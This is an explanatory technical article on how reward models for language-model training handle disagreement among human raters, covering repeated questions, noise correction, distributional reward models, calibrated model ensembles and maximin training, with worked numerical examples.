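If everyone prefers A but slips 30 percent of the time, a rater gives the same answer twice 58 percent of the time, choosing A both times in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and slipping both times in 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). Firm supporters of A and B always repeat their answers. In the last population, the 40 percent who prefer A always repeat their answer, and the indifferent raters do so half the time.

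The right response to the split differs in each case. If raters are making mistakes, the developer should treat the votes for B as errors. If raters form two groups with firm, opposing preferences, a single answer for everyone will disappoint one group. If most raters don't mind which answer they get, the developer might do better to find out what else they care about.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options show only how far one option leads. With a 70 to 30 split, the share of answers given without any real preference could be anything from zero to 60 percent, and the amount of stable disagreement can also vary widely. If two populations produce the same votes, any test that uses those votes to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the populations, and collecting more votes of the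 same kind does not help.

Repeated questions do. Place each rater on a scale from −1 (always chooses B) to 1 (always chooses A), and define stable disagreement as the variance of these positions. Saravanan and colleagues show that

stable disagreement = 2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with himself or herself)

In all three populations, two different raters disagree 42 percent of the time. A single rater asked twice gives different answers 42 percent of the time in the first population, never in the second, and 30 percent of the time in the third. Stable disagreement is therefore 0, 0.84 and 0.24. Developers need to ask raters the same question twice to measure stable disagreement, and to offer a "no preference" option to measure indifference directly.

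The researchers tested this on simulated questions that called for different responses (ignoring the dissent, personalising, or asking for more information) but produced matching vote shares. A rule that used only the votes did little better than guessing. Adding repeated questions and a "no preference" option made the right response reliably identifiable. The simulation had 512 ordinary votes per question and up to 64 extra answers of each kind, far more than the three to five raters who usually judge a pair. But the equation also holds for averages over many questions, so a developer could ask a few people to repeat each of many questions and estimate how much of the disagreement across the dataset is stable.

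Repeating a question is an imperfect test of whether raters want different things. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make disagreement look more stable than it is. Raters can also be consistently wrong, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or by always picking the longer response without reading it. And the test can't distinguish raters who strongly prefer A but carelessly pick B 30 percent of the time from attentive raters who mildly prefer A and pick B just as often. Saravanan and colleagues themselves caution that stable disagreement need not reflect a difference in values that deserves respect.

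### What a second answer from the same rater adds

Developers want to know whether disagreement about a single pair is stable, and also what kinds of rater there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show why developers cannot identify the kinds of rater from one comparison per rater. They assume that each rater scores responses by a weighted sum of features, such as length and formality. Suppose that half the raters have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. The raters then split evenly on every pair of responses. They would also split evenly if they were equally divided over an entirely different set of features, or if they had no preferences at all.

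Asking each rater to choose once among three responses can be enough to distinguish these populations. For example, half the raters might prefer longer responses and half shorter ones. Offered a long, a medium and a short response, they might value their favourite at 2, the medium one at 0 and their least favourite at −2. If they choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three options, about 12 percent choose the medium response. If nobody cared about length, a third would choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that such choices reveal the full mix of feature weights, given unlimited raters and enough variety in the responses.

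Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two ordinary comparisons from each rater can also be enough, provided raters score responses by a weighted sum of known features. For example, if one population is split over length and another over formality, single comparisons divide both populations evenly. The two populations can be distinguished if each rater answers two questions that both set a long response against a short one, with formality varying slightly and at random. People who care about length choose the long response both times or the short response both times. People who care only about formality pick the response whose formality they prefer, so they choose the same length both times only about half the time. Pooled data do not show this difference because they do not record which answers came from the same rater.

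Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one two-way comparison per rater is not enough, and suggest that no limited number would be. The result for two comparisons shows that this broader claim is wrong, at least under the conditions Ge and colleagues set. Those conditions are demanding. The features must be known, utilities must be linear in them, and the developer must be able to create questions that vary the features in any combination. The number of raters required also grows polynomially with the number of features, and a real reward model can have thousands of features.

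Under the same conditions, even one comparison per rater is enough to determine the average feature weights, and therefore which response has the highest mean welfare. This is consistent with the proof that comparisons alone cannot recover the mean ranking, because Ge and colleagues also assume that every rater's weights have the same overall size, meaning that no rater cares more than another overall. That assumption would fail in the student-aid example, where a minority had ten times as much at stake. One comparison per rater is still not enough to determine how far utilities spread around the mean, so it is not enough for any rule that takes inequality into account.

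Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater can replace two if each rater reports whether their preference is strong. Many datasets, including MultiPref, already record something similar. But the proof requires "strong" to mean the same thing to every rater.

Information about raters is needed even when utilities are not linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when the data don't record who gave each answer, no method that minimises an average loss over the comparisons can reliably estimate how much raters vary in their preference between two responses. Nearly all reward models are fitted by minimising such a loss.

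Aiyer and Shao studied how many times developers would need to repeat a question to each person to rank options by mean utility, assuming nothing about how one person's preferences relate to another's. They assume that each person wavers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so someone who chooses A 70 percent of the time values it 0.85 points more than B. With one answer from each such person, their method estimates this difference at 0.40 points on average. With five answers the average estimate is 0.80, and with ten it is 0.84. Because the error shrinks so quickly, the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in mean utility that the ranking has to detect. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. However, the calculation treats all wavering as a sign of weak preference, so careless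 raters would appear to care less than they do.

### What noise correction does to a consistent minority

Methods for handling noisy labels differ mainly in what they treat as the truth. Suppose 80 percent of raters always prefer A on a certain kind of question, 20 percent always prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. As in the student-aid example, a pooled reward model would score A 1.39 points higher than B.

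In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating each rater's error rate. They designed it for medical records, where each question has a correct answer. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. It then gives more weight to the raters who disagree least, re-estimates the answers, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

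In the simplest version, a rater with error rate e gets a weight of ln((1 − e)/e). Suppose the minority raters dissent on 30 percent of all questions in the dataset and the others appear to be wrong on 5 percent. A minority vote then has a weight of 0.85 and a majority vote 2.94, so one majority rater outvotes up to three minority raters. With three raters per pair, ordinary majority labels would favour B on about 10 percent of these pairs, those that happened to get at least two minority raters. After reweighting, B wins only when all three raters come from the minority, which happens on 0.8 percent of pairs. A rater who dissented on more than half of all questions would get a negative weight, so their vote for B would count as evidence for A.

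**Assuming that a share of labels are flipped.** Other methods keep all the labels but change the loss. They assume that a proportion ε of the recorded choices are the reverse of what the rater meant. If p is the true chance of preferring A, the recorded chance is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Training then fits p to the recorded 80 percent. If the developer sets ε to 10 percent, p comes out at 87.5 percent, and A's lead grows from 1.39 to 1.95 points. If the developer sets ε to 20 percent, p is 100 percent. The formula then treats the whole minority as errors, and only a penalty on large scores limits A's lead. A developer who estimates ε from the level of disagreement will tend to get this result.

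Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, filters out suspicious labels during training. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. The method represents the meaning of each prompt and response as a list of numbers, then matches the labels in the data with the reward model's current predictions. A match has a larger penalty when the two texts differ in meaning or when the label differs from the prediction. The algorithm has to match only a set fraction of the labels, so it leaves out those with the largest penalties, and the reward model does not learn from them.

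This works well against artificial errors. Pan and colleagues took three datasets and flipped labels in the training data but not in the test data. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM cut the average squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset (to 0.057). It also had a lower squared error than all fifteen other noise-handling methods they tested. A language model trained with the filtered reward model scored slightly higher on safety tests, for instance 0.745 instead of 0.727 on HarmBench.

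The experiments do not include raters who consistently disagree, and the method would probably discard many of their labels, because it removes labels that contradict those on similar examples. Pan and colleagues found that the method worked best when the fraction of labels kept was about one minus the noise rate. If a developer mistook the 20 percent minority for noise and kept 80 percent of the labels, the best fit would come from dropping every vote for B. Keeping 90 percent would leave the minority with about 11 percent of the remaining labels. The minority's views might survive on topics where its members supplied most of the labels, because their labels would match those on similar examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may fail when noise follows a systematic pattern, but they mention this only in connection with deliberate attacks.

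Some models predict each rater's judgments separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained models that share most of their parameters across raters but have a separate output for each one. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead gave their model information about the rater, such as demographic details and survey answers, so it could also predict the judgments of people who had not labelled anything. Both teams studied judgments such as whether a text is hateful or offensive, not comparisons of chatbot responses.

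A model of this kind can learn that 20 percent of raters prefer B and identify those raters. The minority's preference is still lost if the developer takes a majority vote of the predictions, so someone has to choose a rule for combining them. Training a separate output for each rater also requires enough answers from each one, and using demographic information can make the model's predictions too similar for people of the same background. Sorting raters into groups and fitting one reward model to each group requires less data per person, but it hides differences within the groups.

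Rater-specific models can also help distinguish disagreement from error without repeating any questions. Careless clicks are unpredictable, so knowing who the rater is does not help predict them. If a model given the rater's identity predicts new answers better than a pooled model, at least some of the disagreement is stable. Like repeated questions, this test cannot distinguish a considered preference from a consistent misunderstanding.

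### Why tolerance of random errors says little about minorities

Reward models can cope with many random errors, so one might hope that noise of either kind does little harm. Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy. The researchers describe all four datasets as fairly robust to flipped labels.

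The lower end of this range is weaker evidence of tolerance than it appears, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70 percent, guessing would retain 71 percent of it, and a model that retained 79 percent would be right on only about 55 percent of pairs. The upper end does show tolerance, since a model that retained 95 percent would be right on about 66 percent.

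Random flips have a limited effect because they weaken preferences without reversing them. If 90 percent of raters prefer A and 30 percent of all labels are flipped at random, A still gets 66 percent of the recorded votes. The fitted scores move closer together, but A stays ahead, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. Shen and colleagues found that the models' predicted chances moved towards 50 percent as more labels were flipped.

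Consistent dissent is concentrated on certain questions. Suppose that 20 percent of raters disagree with everyone else on a quarter of the questions, and that the reward model always predicts the majority's answer. It predicts 95 percent of all answers correctly but only 75 percent of the minority's, and it gets every minority answer wrong on the questions that divide the two groups. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, and a test set of majority labels would show no errors.

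Dissenting raters can also reverse the ranking, which random label flips at a rate below 50 percent cannot do given enough data. If people who like long answers make up 30 percent of all raters but 60 percent of those who judge medical questions, a reward model that can distinguish medical questions from others will learn to score long answers higher on medical questions. Whether this is a fault depends on whether patients also want long answers, which flipping labels at random cannot show.

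## Can one reward model represent a spread of opinion?

A reward model can give each response a range of scores instead of a single number, and several such models detect contested responses better than chance. Developers can also use the range to avoid responses that some raters may strongly dislike. But comparisons alone do not determine how wide the range should be, and the range does not identify the people at its low end. A small set of reward models that vote on each pair of responses can reproduce how raters divide, although the individual models do not necessarily correspond to actual groups of people.

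### How distributional preference learning works

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it can represent a split among raters only by moving two scores closer together. Their model instead gives each response a distribution of utilities, which should cover the different values raters place on it. The spread is meant to reflect disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain however many comparisons developers collect.

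One version of the method assumes that each response's utilities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of the rater's choice. If a's mean is one point above b's and both standard deviations are 1, a should win 76 percent of comparisons. Raising a's standard deviation to 3 lowers this to 62 percent, although the means have not moved.

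The categorical version replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced utility levels between 0 and 1, and the network outputs a probability for each. The distribution for a response that divides people can therefore have one peak near 0 and another near 1. To predict how response a compares with response b, the method adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which a's level is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

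Both versions draw the two utilities independently, as if a different person had judged each response. Suppose half the raters value a at 3 and b at 2, and the other half value them at −3 and −4. Everyone prefers a, but independent draws from these distributions would put a ahead only 75 percent of the time. To fit the unanimous choices, training must shrink the spread relative to the gap between the means, which hides that half the raters dislike both responses.

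Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each response)

An r² of 1 would mean that the responses account for all the variation in utility. A lower r² means that hidden context matters more. In the coin-toss simulation, the method produced wide distributions only for the alternatives whose utility depended on the toss, as intended.

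### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

For a more realistic test, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters compared some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both does not receive the objective, which is therefore hidden context. At first, the reward models could infer the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original rater, the two agreed 63 percent of the time.

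The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, with the lowest r² on the combined data, but their values for the same data differ, so an r² is informative only when compared with others from the same version. Even within one version, r² can be misleading because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the mean of every response to one prompt would change no prediction, but it could raise the variance of the means and therefore r².

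The researchers then tested whether the spread could help a reward model reject harmful answers. They collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They scored responses either by the mean of the distribution or by its 0.01 quantile, the value that utility falls below only 1 percent of the time. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

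| Reward model | Training data | Scored by | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
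| Categorical | Combined | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Combined | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, preferring the harmful response more often. Scoring by the low quantile reduced these errors, because it penalises a response that rates well on one objective and badly on the other. With this scoring, the categorical model made 25 errors on 187 pairs, compared with the standard model's 47, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The mean-and-variance model made 38 errors, and a difference of nine could easily be chance. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked existing responses and did not train a chatbot with them.

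The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling objective, not a difference between people. The researchers knew the two objectives and mixed them evenly, and the objectives conflicted strongly on the test prompts. Raters differ in many smaller ways at once, and a response that some dislike is usually not dangerous. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong conflict between two sets of instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary disagreement over length, tone or politics.

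### Whom a low quantile protects

The low quantile helped on jailbreaks because the people who would object to a harmful response had good reason to. In general, it protects whoever dislikes a response, regardless of what anyone else would gain. In the student-aid example, the lowest utility is −1 if a response mentions the Pell Grant and 0 if it does not, so a low quantile favours leaving the grant out to spare well-off students a minor annoyance.

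The bell curve makes this worse. Utility in that example has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so a model that learned both correctly would put the 0.01 quantile at about −9, even though no user loses more than 1. Because the curve is symmetrical, strong enthusiasm for a response counts against it as much as strong dislike.

For a single prompt, an accurate 0.01 quantile works much like maximin, provided every group makes up more than 1 percent of raters. Over many prompts, the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose that on one prompt, one response is worth 10 to the first group and 4 to the second, while another is worth 5 to both. On a second prompt, the values are the same but the groups are reversed. The low quantile rule selects the response worth 5 both times, so each group averages 5. Selecting the other response both times would give each group an average of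 7. Maximin applied to each group's average would select those responses, but it requires knowing that the same people who lose on the first prompt gain on the second. A separate distribution for each response does not contain that information.

The low end of the distribution may not reflect dissent, since careless ratings also widen the spread. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes such randomness in the labels, which remains however much data developers collect, from a reward model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. A model can also predict a wide spread for an unfamiliar response because it has learned little about similar ones. Avoiding such responses may be a sensible precaution against error, but it doesn't help people whose preferences differ.

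### What the spread measures with real raters

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that on open-ended questions, ordinary reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely for responses on which people disagreed. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the original mean-and-variance loss on real raters, the resulting models predicted only 53 percent of individual choices in MultiPref and 57 percent in HelpSteer2, against 65 to 68 percent for Bradley-Terry models. The mean-and-variance models detected sharply contested pairs only slightly better than guessing, with scores of 0.55 and 0.57. The original loss ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike, whereas Zhang and colleagues' more accurate version uses that information.

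Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, since doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. This alone would do little harm, because doubling does not affect which response has the higher quantile. A more serious problem arises when a prompt has only two responses, as in HelpSteer2. The model must then estimate two means and two standard deviations from one number, the share of raters who preferred the first response.

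For example, suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a to b. The formula fits this split if both standard deviations are 1 and a's mean is 0.74 points higher than b's. It fits equally well if a's standard deviation rises to 3 and its mean is 1.66 points higher. The 0.01 quantile ranks a first in the first case and b first in the second. Only what the network has learned from other prompts can favour one fit over the other.

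Fang and colleagues solve the problem in theory by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. They still assume that raters' scores follow a bell curve. With the bars at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low bar for 84 percent of raters and the high bar for 50 percent has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69 percent put it above the low bar and the high-bar share stays at 50 percent, the standard deviation is 2.

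In their experiments, the plain mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated. The extra labels weakened that correlation and improved accuracy on RewardBench. When they trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72 percent for Bradley-Terry to 80 percent, but accuracy on PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, fell from 59 to 58 percent.

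The extra labels came from language models or from another reward model, which gave each response a single score that either met a threshold or did not. No human raters supplied them, so they contain no disagreement between people. Their contribution to the learned spread mostly reflects how hard it is for the network to predict another model's score, and some of the gain on RewardBench may come from learning that model's judgments. Using lower quantiles also selected better responses from a batch, but a third reward model judged their quality.

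Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, made a more direct comparison with human ratings. Their reward model uses diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. The model gradually turns random noise into a score, guided by a language model's internal representation of the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form a distribution of any shape, including one with several peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also allows several peaks, by predicting a probability for each of a fixed set of scores.

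Wang and colleagues compared the model's predicted distributions with the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, probability had to move an average of 0.80 points to turn the predicted distribution into the raters' distribution. A baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response scored 1.03, so the model learned something about individual responses. For correctness, the model did better than this baseline on the same measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on two others. All the baselines were simple, so the comparison does not show that a distribution with several peaks works better than a bell curve fitted to each response.

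The model also produced separated peaks more often when raters disagreed, as it should. It did so for 63 percent of responses that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, and for 38 percent of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. The model therefore often predicted a divided audience when raters roughly agreed, though each response had so few raters that some of those audiences may really be divided.

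When Wang and colleagues let the model skip the 30 percent of cases in which its score distributions overlapped most, accuracy on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A standard reward model could also abstain when two scores are close, so some of this gain may not require a distribution. When the model had to pick a response every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

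### A set of reward models that vote

Another approach is to keep several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking, and allow the rankings to differ. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that rank the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

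In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, a single Bradley-Terry model mispredicted A's win rate against two of its three rivals. Two reward models, one for each group's ranking, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, predict the win rate for every pair exactly. The method requires several raters per pair, but it doesn't require their identities.

A small set of reward models can always approximate the spread of opinion well. If we draw k raters at random and use each one's preferences as a reward model, the share of the sample that prefers the first response has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share in the whole population. This is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so some set of k models has a squared error of 1/(4k) or less. Twenty-five models are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points, however large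 the population is.

The proof shows that such a set exists but doesn't explain how to find it, because nobody observes raters' complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for one prompt with every vote share known. In practice, they train the models one at a time and readjust all the weights after each addition. The first model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns the remaining error.

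The paper also proves that developers can keep extreme viewpoints out of the set by removing outliers, meaning models that disagree with raters far more often than the best possible model does, with only a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak for very divided populations because it is only useful against models that disagree with raters more than twice as often as the best possible model does. In MultiPref, the majority on each pair averages 63 percent, so even the best model disagrees with a random rater 37 percent of the time. A model that always opposed the majority would disagree 63 percent of the time, which is less than twice 37 percent, so the guarantee would not exclude it.

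Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, in which reward models cast the votes instead of people. On all four, two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single reward model could achieve if it always voted for the response it scored higher. This is a low bar, because on a 70 to 30 split, a single vote for the majority has a squared error of 0.09, while two models that always disagree have an error of 0.04. A single Bradley-Terry model can predict 70 percent and have no error. The result shows that the set captures some of the division among raters, but not that it predicts vote shares better than a standard reward model's probabilities do.

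The models did rank responses differently. To see what this would mean for users, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of several prompts and looked at which one each model scored highest. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top response for all five models shown was cautious and neutral, though the responses differed in length and emphasis. So disagreement between the models does not guarantee that users will see opposing views.

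There are several ways to deploy the set once each reward model has its own trained policy:

- A system can collect a response from every policy and either show them all or merge them into one answer.
- It can pick the policy that best matches what a user has said they want.
- It can choose a policy at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.

The random method reproduces the population's diversity over many conversations, but it does not match each answer to the user who receives it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the student-aid example, one user in five would hear about the grant, and most of those users would be well off. Matching answers to users requires some information about them. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these methods.

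Calibration also reproduces raters' mistakes. If everyone prefers A but slips 30 percent of the time, a perfectly calibrated set gives 30 percent of its weight to models that prefer B, so random selection would favour B 30 percent of the time even though nobody wants it. Linking each model to particular raters might help, since a careless rater would be easier to recognise. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tried this with text classifiers and found that it helped only when each rater had supplied enough labels. On a dataset with 670 raters who had labelled different amounts, drawing labels at random from all raters worked better.

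Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated set, like pooled comparisons, cannot show which response most raters would put first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) studies models that predict the probability of each complete ranking. These models require richer data, and even ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

The same gap prevents developers from treating the models as groups of people. In the earlier example, the rankings b, a, c and c, a, b produced the same even splits as a, b, c and c, b, a, so two equally weighted models with either pair of rankings would be equally well calibrated. If a first place is worth 2, a second place 1 and a third place 0, maximin chooses a for the first pair and b for the second, so the winner would depend on which pair training happened to find.

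## How does training for the worst-off group work, and what has it achieved?

Training for the worst-off group requires a separate reward model for each group, so the data must record which rater made each comparison. The best-known method, MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits these models and then trains one policy to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. In their experiments, simulated minorities did better under maximin than under pooling. But on average, pooling equal amounts of data from both groups produced more than half of that gain. Later tests have given mixed results.

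### Sorting raters into groups

Halpern and colleagues describe a typical way of representing several viewpoints, which is to cluster raters by demographics or by patterns in their answers and fit a reward model to each cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues use only the answers. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the results settle:

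1. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. It refits each reward model to the comparisons of the raters now assigned to it, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

To decide which model predicts a rater best, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each model gives to the rater's actual choices. Over ten comparisons, a model that gave every choice a 70 percent chance gets a product of 0.028, and one that gave every choice a 50 percent chance gets 0.001. The first product is much larger, so the algorithm puts the rater in the first model's group. After a single comparison, the products would be 0.7 and 0.5, and the rater could well end up in the wrong group.

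This alternation is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for data that come from several hidden sources. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' error rates works in much the same way, but it reduces the influence of raters who keep disagreeing with the majority, whereas here they can form their own group.

The algorithm places every rater in exactly one group. It cannot determine how many groups there are, so the developer has to choose the number. In Aouad and colleagues' test, the algorithm did worse with three or five groups than with two.

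### Raising the lowest score

Once each group has a reward model, training looks for the policy that maximises

lowest group score − β × (distance from the reference policy)

where a group's score is the average that its reward model gives to the policy's responses, over all prompts. A group can therefore lose on one prompt if it gains enough on another.

Each round of training generates responses with the current policy, calculates each group's average score, and updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning step that uses only the lowest-scoring group's reward model. If the averages are 2.0 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the second group's reward model guides the updates until its average catches up. After that, the two reward models tend to alternate, unless one group's average stays lower however much training favours it.

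The loop has to compare scores from separately fitted reward models, but the Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores within each model. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, training will largely follow that model and ignore the rest. They therefore put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

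The same paper shows, by a minimax theorem, that the maximin policy is also the best policy for a particular weighted average of the groups' reward models. The weights are the least favourable ones, meaning those that make the best achievable weighted score as low as possible. In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, maximin chose D. Mean welfare would also choose D if the majority had less than a third of the weight instead of 60 percent. During training, each group's share of the updates acts as its weight.

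A single reward function can always lead to the maximin policy if it gives each group the right weight. Pooling instead weights each group by the number of comparisons it supplied, and it averages the groups' choices rather than their scores.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the maximin policy. For each response, it raises the probability under each group's own best policy to the power of that group's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Their method, MPO, trains a separate policy for each group and combines them with this formula, so it needs no further reinforcement learning. However, the developer must keep all the policies in memory.

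### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate maximin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward model. They define a group's alignment gap as how far the pooled policy falls short of the best policy for that group. The group's own reward model supplies the scores, and both policies pay the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. For a group u, the theorem states that

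gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L D²) × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair of responses is just the difference between the groups' chances of preferring the first. With more groups, ε is group u's distance from some other group, minus the largest distance between that group and any of the rest. The remaining symbols describe the set-up:

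- β is the penalty weight.
- D is an upper limit on the size of the features that describe a response.
- λ is larger when the features vary in every direction.
- L is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response.

The pooled policy must fall short for a group by at least some amount, which grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

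The proof first shows that the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), and then that the gap is at least proportional to the square of this difference. The result should therefore contain ε²(1 − η)², but the published formula leaves out the squares. Both quantities are below 1, so squaring them makes the guaranteed gap smaller, though it does not change the direction of the result. For example, if ε is 0.3 and the group supplies 20 percent of the data, their product falls from 0.24 to 0.058.

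The theorem is of little use for estimating the gap in a real language model. A model can produce so many responses that the least likely one has a minute probability, which makes L enormous and the guaranteed gap practically zero. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that one Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the groups' combined choices exactly. The second assumption can fail, as it did in the example with responses A to D.

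A simpler argument gives the exact gap. It follows from the formula for the best policy that, for any policy at all,

gap = β × (distance from the group's own best policy)

where the distance is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The gap is zero only if the two policies are identical. If two groups have different best policies, every single policy must therefore fall short for at least one of them, and this includes the maximin policy.

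Suppose that 80 percent of raters give response A a score of 1 and response B a score of −1, and the other 20 percent give the reverse. The two responses start out equally likely, and β is 1. Each group's best policy would produce the response that group prefers 88 percent of the time.

| Policy | Produces A | Gap for the 80% | Gap for the 20% | Average gap, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
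| Pooled | 73% | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Maximin halves the larger gap but increases the average gap. The policy also stays as it was before training, because any move towards one group's favourite would lower the other group's score. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either policy, since both leave gaps.

Economists call this gap regret. If its size is what matters, the natural rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, an algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues built on this rule. The rule and maximin can lead to opposite policies. In the student-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant leaves most users 1 unit worse off and the others 10 units better off. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, maximin would never mention the grant, because that would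 push the majority below zero. Minimising the largest regret would mention it ten times in eleven, because the poorer students lose far more from silence than everyone else loses from the mention.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) addresses the choice between the average and the worst case more directly, with a lemma that compares two policies. The first policy gives the worst-off group some amount less than the second does, and gives everyone else the same amount more. If the worst-off group makes up 20 percent of the population and the amount is 1 unit, the first policy raises the mean by 0.6 but lowers the worst-off group's score by 1. Maximizing the average selects the first policy whenever the worst-off group is a minority, while maximin always selects the second. The lemma explains what a developer gets by choosing maximin, but whether it is right to reject the higher average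 is a moral question.

### The film-review experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews using prompts from the film website IMDb. In the preference data, 80 percent of the comparisons favored the more positive review, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and the other 20 percent favored the shorter one. The pooled policy wrote very positive reviews, but they were longer than the minority wanted. The maximin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

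This was an easy case for maximin because the two groups' preferences did not conflict. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both. The experiment shows that pooling can neglect a group's preference even when satisfying it would not have made the majority worse off. It does not test maximin when helping one group means giving the other something worse.

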